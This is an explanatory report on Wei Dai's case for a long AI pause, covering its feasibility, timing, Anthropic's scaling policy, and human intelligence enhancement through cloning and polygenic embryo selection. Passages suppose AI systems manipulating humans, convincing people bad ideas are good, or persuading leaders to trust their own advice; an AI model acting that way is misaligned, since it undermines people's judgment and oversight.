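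In 2019 Dai described the Long Reflection as coming after AI, but he later asked whether it was supposed to come before or after superintelligence. Ord said he had imagined it coming before, and thought MacAskill had too. During the Reflection, people would build narrower, safer tools, like Wikipedia or theorem-proving programs. Ord would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people were sure that the risk was low or couldn't be avoided, or had found a safer version.

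Ord and Dai disagree about whether safety or reflection comes first. Ord wants humanity to deal with current dangers and build good defences before it turns to reflection. Dai thinks humanity can be safe from catastrophe only once the self-correction has largely finished. Until then, flawed people could commit permanently to a wrong direction or end the process early out of overconfidence. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them, though he admits that removing every trap first and reflecting afterwards is a simplification. If Dai is right, a pause would be dangerous for most of its length, and the only case for it is that continuing to develop AI would be worse.

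Ord also wasn't sure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. Dai could answer that philosophers who know the same arguments reach incompatible conclusions, so many of them must be wrong. That gives the statement a meaning but leaves open how good at philosophy people would have to be before they could safely go ahead with AI.

### Whether a long pause could happen

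A commenter who has thought since the early 1990s that usefully long pauses aren't feasible told Dai that even a consensus wouldn't produce one, though there might be a tiny "speed bump", and that if humanity avoided extinction it would be by luck. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues this from decision theory. A government that has agreed to a pause can't know how likely a rival is to cheat in secret, or how likely the cheating is to succeed. The post therefore applies minimax regret, a rule that picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss compared with the best choice in hindsight. Being the only country with a superintelligence would be worth an astronomical amount, while getting caught cheating would bring sanctions or military strikes. Keeping the agreement therefore carries the larger possible regret, so the rule favours cheating.

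But the rule ignores how likely each outcome is. It would favour cheating even if inspectors caught 999 cheats out of 1,000. The result also changes if a government might lose control of the superintelligence it builds, since cheating could then also lead to an astronomical loss. Secret cheating is still a serious problem, particularly for a pause that has to survive changes of government over decades.

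Another commenter doubted that even a pause of decades would be long enough, because people have been trying for centuries to solve the principal-agent problem, which is how to get someone acting on your behalf to serve your interests and not their own. Dai accepts that his process may fail, but he expects later decades to be more productive than earlier ones because more intelligent people would be growing up, so his answer depends on his case for enhancement.

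In a separate discussion of metaphilosophy, one commenter objected that Dai had made the problem too big, and feared that he would use the lack of a solution to an overly general question to justify something as drastic as a pause, without showing why anyone has to solve it. The commenter thought it would be much easier to secure 80 to 90% of the future's value, through philosophy and politics together, than all of it, and had hopes for moral trade, in which people with different values make deals that leave each side better off. Someone replied that narrowing the question too soon leads back to the strategies people wanted an alternative to, and that metaphilosophy deserves at least one full-time researcher. That seems right, but justifying a worldwide halt to AI takes a much stronger argument than justifying one researcher.

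### Pausing for less time, or later

A commenter on MacAskill's post argued that Dai was neglecting short slowdowns. If the value of a slowdown rises with the logarithm of how long AI's period of rapid self-improvement lasts, then stretching that period from six months to a year is worth as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier. The commenter thought the real relationship probably favours short delays even more, because research usually has diminishing returns and a little extra time stops people from being taken by surprise.

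Dai answered that his warning about overconfidence didn't depend on the shape of the curve, but he gave three reasons why longer pauses might be worth disproportionately more. More intelligent people would come of age and speed up the work. Humanity might also reach a point where it understands enough to make a good decision about AI, and the last bit of progress before that point would be extremely valuable. Finally, several problems may all have to be solved correctly, which he illustrated by comparing f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10) with f⁴.

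If f is the chance of solving one problem and x is the length of the pause in years, the formula gives a 50% chance with no pause, 75% after ten years and 88% after twenty. The second decade adds half as much as the first. With four independent problems of this kind, the chance of solving them all is 6%, then 32%, then 59%, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first. This shows how a long pause can be worth more than it seems. But the 10 in the formula makes the chance of failure halve every ten years, which amounts to assuming that progress takes decades. With a 1 in its place, the same gains would take two years instead of twenty.

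Others would rather pause later. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thought a pause could plausibly do ten times as much good once AI can help significantly with the problems, so he would choose an international pause in two years over one now. He called this view tentative and supported efforts to bring a pause closer. A reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* compared pausing now to learning to build a steel skyscraper by building a wooden treehouse.

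Dai asked why there could be only one pause. He argued that an early pause would set a precedent and create the means for a later one, and that people could use it to work out how to make AI better at philosophy. If they waited, he expected AI to speed up mathematics, coding and the manipulation of humans much more than philosophy. It could even slow philosophy down by convincing people that bad ideas are good. Someone replied that AI won't speed up philosophy if it can't do it properly, but that AI systems have been pretty good at it so far. Dai admitted that if humanity has the willpower for only one short pause, it is unclear when to use it.

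*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (2026) supports Dai on the timing. It concedes that job losses to AI could anger people enough to make governments more willing to pause, even with more money at stake, but argues that this possibility is no reason to put off trying. It adds that by the time governments have the political support and rules they need, "as soon as possible" may already mean human-level AI.

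### If there is no pause

The forum user who asked Dai for a plan B also asked how he would spend a hypothetical $1 billion on AI labour in the critical period. Dai said it would depend on what the AI was like, but that he would first try to get good strategic advice from it. He expects AI companies to neglect the ability to give such advice and focus on getting concrete tasks done. If the AI were highly competent, one could ask it which questions to ask, or what else to do with the money. Political leaders and the public would then have to see the advice and trust it, and Dai thought the AI could help with that too.

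Dai's plan B needs AI to be good at long-range strategy, which he doesn't expect by default. He has warned for years that AI may be bad at it because strategy, like philosophy, lacks training data and quick feedback. An AI that helps persuade leaders to trust its own advice also comes close to the manipulation he fears. He recognises some of this, and has called strategic competence even more double-edged than philosophical competence. One commenter suggested building tools that make groups of people better at strategy, which would leave more of the judgment with humans, though Dai thinks humans are terrible at strategy.

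Plan B may well be the one that matters. Davidson wrote that a pause was very far from happening but might well be needed in two years. That would leave little time to agree on any pause, let alone one lasting decades.

Dai doesn't sound hopeful either. He thinks AI seems likely to take off while most philosophical problems are still wide open. He is puzzled that philosophers who publish estimates of the existential risk from AI still put it at around 10%, and he asked why they don't argue, as he does, that the difficulty of philosophy is an additional reason to pause. But a 10% risk is already a strong reason to pause, so raising the estimate may matter less than getting governments to act on it.

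AI companies have proposed their own conditions for stopping. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities.

Like Dai, Anthropic made AI progress depend on a condition rather than a date. But its policy let AI become more powerful in stages, with stricter safeguards at each one, whereas Dai wants people to correct themselves before anyone builds superintelligence. The safeguards were meant to stop people from stealing or misusing the models and to keep the models under control. They didn't require anyone to become better at philosophy, and Dai thinks humans can't yet be trusted with control of superintelligence. One company's promise also doesn't bind its rivals, while Dai's pause would have to hold in every country able to build advanced AI.

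## How people would be made more intelligent, and whether that would help

Dai's case for producing more intelligent people during a pause goes back to 2011, when he argued that people below some level of intelligence must have almost no chance of building a Friendly AI. Humans seemed to him, at best, barely clever enough to build an unfriendly superintelligence. Making it Friendly as well is extra work, so it would be surprising if the same level of intelligence were enough for both.

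He also assumed that the risk of building an unfriendly AI by accident rises and then falls as the builders become more intelligent. Presumably people far less intelligent than us couldn't build a superintelligence at all, while people far more intelligent would either control what they built or know not to try. Dai thought the risk was already high with today's researchers. But nobody knows at what level of intelligence the risk peaks, and if they are still below that level, a small gain in intelligence would make an accident more likely.

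One reader objected that people build things with knowledge as well as intelligence, and that accumulated knowledge took humans from windmills to space shuttles. Dai replied that he was considering only the next hundred years, because after that enhancement would probably arrive without anyone pushing for it. A pause would relax that time limit. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, guessed that people with IQs of 130 to 170 could work out Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years if they tackled the right problems and weren't in a race. If he was right, a long enough pause would achieve some of what Dai wanted from enhancement.

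### Ten thousand von Neumanns

In 2012 Dai estimated that 10,000 clones of John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing, would cost $100 billion, or $10 million each. He compared the total to the cost of the Apollo programme and put it at about 0.25% of the world's annual output. He called such a group a "modest superintelligence" because it might steer the future without anyone having to build an AI that rapidly improves itself.

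Nobody could clone a human, and a commenter warned that even a working method would probably cause many miscarriages, early deaths and damaged children for each success. Dai also wanted the clones to grow up working together towards a set goal. Someone else thought that achieving this reliably was less plausible than enhancing intelligence.

Another objection was that the clones would regress towards the mean. Exceptional people usually owe part of their ability to upbringing and luck, which a clone doesn't inherit. Suppose von Neumann was one in a billion and genes account for half of the variation in intelligence. His clones would then have an average IQ of about 145, which roughly one person in 740 reaches. About five of the 10,000 clones would reach 180, Dai's mark for a genius. If genes account for 80%, the average would be about 172 and more than a thousand clones would reach 180. So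 the plan could still work despite regression, but the number of geniuses it produces depends heavily on how much of the variation is genetic.

The plan's political problems are worse. Dai thought that any country that carried it out would have a reasonable chance of gaining an insurmountable lead in the most important technologies, and so considerable control over the future. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), he criticised MIRI's old plan partly because its success would have given a small group the power to alter the world. The same objection applies to a government with 10,000 von Neumanns.

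In 2022 Dai called for funding for the 2011 strategy, which he thought could still add a few percentage points to humanity's chance of avoiding disaster. By then he would have given the children a well-rounded education, to help with whatever problems humanity faced, instead of raising them specifically for AI safety. One reader suggested that AI safety organisations could begin by paying for IVF and genetic scores as a staff benefit. Another thought that lifting children out of poverty, with better food, safety and schooling, would bring the same gain in intelligence more cheaply and fairly. This objection is weak against a plan to produce a few geniuses, but strong against Dai's next proposal, which was to raise everybody's intelligence a little.

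### What embryo selection would add

The subsidised embryo selection in Dai's 2024 plan would rely on polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants in an embryo's DNA. If a couple implant the embryo with the highest score instead of picking one at random, the expected gain in IQ points is roughly:

E(n) × r × 15/√2

Here n is the number of embryos, r is the correlation between the score and IQ, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. E(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations, and is 1.54 for ten embryos. The formula divides by √2 because embryos with the same parents have only about half as much genetic variance as unrelated people. If r is 0.4, choosing from ten embryos gains about 6.5 IQ points.

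The highest within-family figure so far appears to come from *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), which studied 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health database. It found a correlation of 0.406 among unrelated people and an equivalent figure of 0.355 within families. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that sibling studies are especially important here because, among unrelated people, a score can pick up the advantages of a well-off family, which are the same for all of a couple's embryos.

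The researchers then corrected for the test, which has 13 questions, takes a few minutes and gives the same person somewhat different results on different days. This raised the within-family figure to 0.456. The correction makes sense in principle, because parents care about a child's ability and not about luck on one short test. The formula then gives these gains in IQ points:

| Embryos to choose from | Uncorrected (r = 0.355) | Corrected (r = 0.456) |
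|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 9.4 | 12.1 |

The researchers' company sells the score, and they withheld the details of how they built it. One of the three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless the details were included. Couples often have fewer than ten embryos to choose from, and the best one may not lead to a birth. The score also works less well for people without European ancestry. In an American sample, it was about 66% as strong for African Americans as for people of European ancestry, and 59% as strong for East Asian Americans, though the second figure is very uncertain. A subsidy open to everyone would therefore help some groups more than others. But the researchers checked 20 psychological traits for harmful side effects and found mostly favourable associations, such as fewer ADHD symptoms.

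*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues that selection has limited value for traits that vary continuously, such as IQ, even though choosing the embryo with the lowest risk of a disease can sometimes nearly halve the relative risk. A seven-point gain is modest for one family but would matter more across a population. If everyone gained 7.4 points and IQ still followed a bell curve, the share of people above 145 would rise from one in 740 to about one in 160. The share above 180 would rise about thirteenfold, if the bell curve still holds at scores that high.

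Three generations would take 75 to 90 years. Three gains of 7.4 points total about 22, but the gains may not add up fully. Someone from a selected family who has children with someone from an unselected family passes on only half of the gain on average. Selection also uses up some of the genetic variation that the next round needs. And because researchers fit the score to people alive today, it may predict less well for people with different combinations of genes or a different upbringing. Better scores and more embryos would increase the gains.

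Parents can already buy tests to help them select embryos for intelligence. Genomic Prediction launched the first commercial polygenic test for embryos in 2019, according to EuroFertile's *Polygenic Embryo Screening (PGT-P)*, and Herasight sells a test that predicts cognitive ability. Selecting for intelligence is legal in the United States, while Britain lets clinics test embryos only for serious medical conditions. According to an article in Live Science (2026), there is no agreed standard for how accurate the science must be before people use it, and companies face few consequences for misleading advertising.

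Getting most people to test their embryos for intelligence would be much harder than making the test available. In older surveys, between 13% and 28% of people approved of such testing. That could change, since approval of IVF was similarly low before the first IVF baby in 1978 and rose sharply afterwards. But nearly everyone would also need to conceive by IVF, which is expensive and unpleasant and often fails.

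Iterated embryo selection, which Carl Shulman described in 2009, could go much further. Scientists would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and repeat, completing several generations of selection in a fraction of one human generation. *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* argues that the existing gene pool has enough variation to produce people far beyond the smartest who have ever lived. The missing step is making working human eggs and sperm from other cells, which SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* still describes as a goal. Each round would also make the embryos less like the people on whom researchers tested the score used to select them.

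### Whether there would be time

Yudkowsky objected early on that AI might arrive before the enhanced people did. This objection has become stronger as AI has improved, since a child selected today wouldn't be doing research until the late 2040s. Yet Yudkowsky now favours enhancement. He has summed up his message to humanity as "back off and augment", rather than back off and look for a clever theory. In a 2023 interview he doubted that genetically engineered people would grow up in time, though he didn't rule it out.

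Yudkowsky gives his reasons on the companion site to his book with Soares. *Why would making humans smarter help?* argues that an AI able to solve the alignment problems that defeat the best human researchers would have to be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check whether its proposals were safe. Making people smarter is another way to give the problem to someone more able. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* says that enhanced humans could never compete with a superintelligence but might help humanity find a way out. Yudkowsky and Dai now want much the same thing, though Dai puts more weight on philosophy.

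Dai isn't sure why so few people took up enhancement after 2011. Justin Shovelain had circulated a document making the case for it, and most of the two dozen people he showed it to had more or less agreed. Dai left the subject alone because Shovelain's effort seemed to be going well and because he didn't think it was what he did best. He suspects that Yudkowsky's enthusiasm for building Friendly AI put people off enhancement, but he has no direct evidence.

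Money could shorten the wait. According to one estimate in the comments on Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2025), $200 million to $1 billion might make large genetic gains technically possible within five or ten years. But the children would still have to grow up, so Dai's plan for enhancement can't work without his pause unless someone finds a way to enhance adults. A reader of *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* accepted that dramatic enhancement was possible but could barely see a route to a ban on AI, let alone one that lasted long enough.

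### Whether cleverer people would make AI safer

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem in reply to *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, in a comment he described as about a quarter devil's advocacy. He thinks the world's existing geniuses have done more to advance unfriendly AI than Friendly AI, and that more of them would probably speed up all research, bringing humanity to the same outcome sooner. He didn't think present-day evidence supported the idea that people would become safer once they were clever enough to see the danger. He also doubted that a few thousand geniuses would end up in charge, since millions of people are already cleverer than many of those who run governments and companies.

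Dai had answered part of this in 2011. He argued that smarter researchers would find the dangers more obvious and would be less tempted to skimp on safety, because building a Friendly AI would seem less difficult to them. Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence enhancement, makes a similar argument in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). He says that most leaders of AI research don't want everyone to die, and that they would find it harder to dismiss warnings from large numbers of people who were obviously smarter and better informed than they were. He also thinks good outcomes take more ideas than bad ones do, especially when there is only one chance to get something right, so extra intelligence should help safety more than it helps recklessness.

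As a quick test, Benson-Tilsen also asks whether making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI. He thinks it wouldn't, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were exactly the best one, so he thinks raising it would probably help. He doesn't call this a proof, and Dai's account of accidental disaster suggests that lowering intelligence would reduce the risk. If humans are barely clever enough to build an unfriendly superintelligence, then slightly less clever humans couldn't build one at all.

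In part 2 he looks for reasons why enhancement might do harm, though he doesn't believe all of them. Work on making AI more powerful splits easily into separate experiments with quick results, so it can use large numbers of fairly clever people. Alignment has fewer useful experiments, and much of its progress consists of understanding why an approach can't work, so it gains most from a few extremely clever people. This is awkward for Dai's 2024 plan, because universal embryo selection would produce many people who are slightly cleverer and far fewer who are extremely clever.

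A pause would weaken Byrnes's objection, since the enhanced people couldn't join an AI company and train a larger model. Regulators can detect large training runs by the chips and energy they use. But Benson-Tilsen points out that people can do theoretical work on AI with ordinary computers, and he expects enhancement to speed up this kind of research more than large training runs. After a few decades, someone might know how to build a superintelligence with far less hardware. Enhancement would then make the pause more worthwhile but harder to enforce.

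As for the worry that enhanced people would dominate everyone else, Benson-Tilsen, much like Dai, assumes that anyone could have the technology, and he thinks wide access would help the majority restrain a reckless minority. However, he recognises that the first large group to benefit might form a close community, make the same mistakes and persuade everyone else to trust them. Subsidies would help, but some families would still benefit a generation before others.

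### Whether intelligence brings philosophical competence

The hardest question is whether the enhanced people would be better at philosophy. Muehlhauser doubted it in 2013. He thought that if people with IQs of 130 to 170 couldn't work out Friendly AI in time, they would probably lack rationality and philosophical skill, and he wasn't confident that either improves predictably above an IQ of about 140. He knew too many people with very high IQs who held what he considered terrible ideas about what an AI should maximise.

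Dai was more hopeful in 2024, although he had noticed that many intelligent people hold poor views on AI risk. He asked a newcomer to the field how they had caught up so quickly. The newcomer listed eight qualities, including nonconformity, a love of mathematics, an interest in philosophy and the resilience to face frightening ideas, and thought that all eight had been necessary. Dai replied that more intelligence would directly or indirectly improve at least half of them. That may be true, but if all eight are necessary, someone who improves in half of them can still fail because they lack the others.

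A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* was more pessimistic, concluding that intelligence does surprisingly little for strategic competence. The commenter estimated that about 11 million people have IQs above 145, later cutting the figure to six or seven million, and that almost none of them were trying to do anything about the risk from AI. But almost nobody of any IQ works on AI risk. Suppose 2,000 people do, and 500 of them have IQs above 145. People with IQs above 145 would then be several hundred times as likely as everyone else to work on it. So the commenter's figures show that intelligence isn't enough, but it could still help.

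Philosophers themselves are probably better evidence. Philosophy students already score among the highest of any subject on the verbal part of the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants, yet philosophers still can't settle their main questions. On the other hand, the people who made lasting progress on the foundations of mathematics, such as Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, were very clever. But they made that progress by turning philosophical questions into mathematical ones, and nobody knows how many of the remaining questions can be treated this way.

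Even enormous intelligence might not bring agreement about ethics. A reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* argued that everything people learn affects how they understand what they learn next, so two people could think equally hard about their values, read the same books in a different order and reach different conclusions. The reader also thought that much moral progress comes from people with different blind spots correcting each other. If so, 10,000 clones who grew up together would be a poor choice of philosophers, because they would probably share many blind spots.

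Benson-Tilsen replies to this doubt that judgment and wisdom are difficult cognitive tasks too, so more intelligence should help with them. But he also sees a danger in making people more capable without making them wiser, which he compares to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. Dai seemed closer to this worry by 2026, when he listed flaws that even enhancement might not fix.

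Parents also could not select for philosophical competence instead. To build a polygenic score for it, researchers would first have to measure it in hundreds of thousands of people, and they have no test of it comparable to an IQ test for reasoning.
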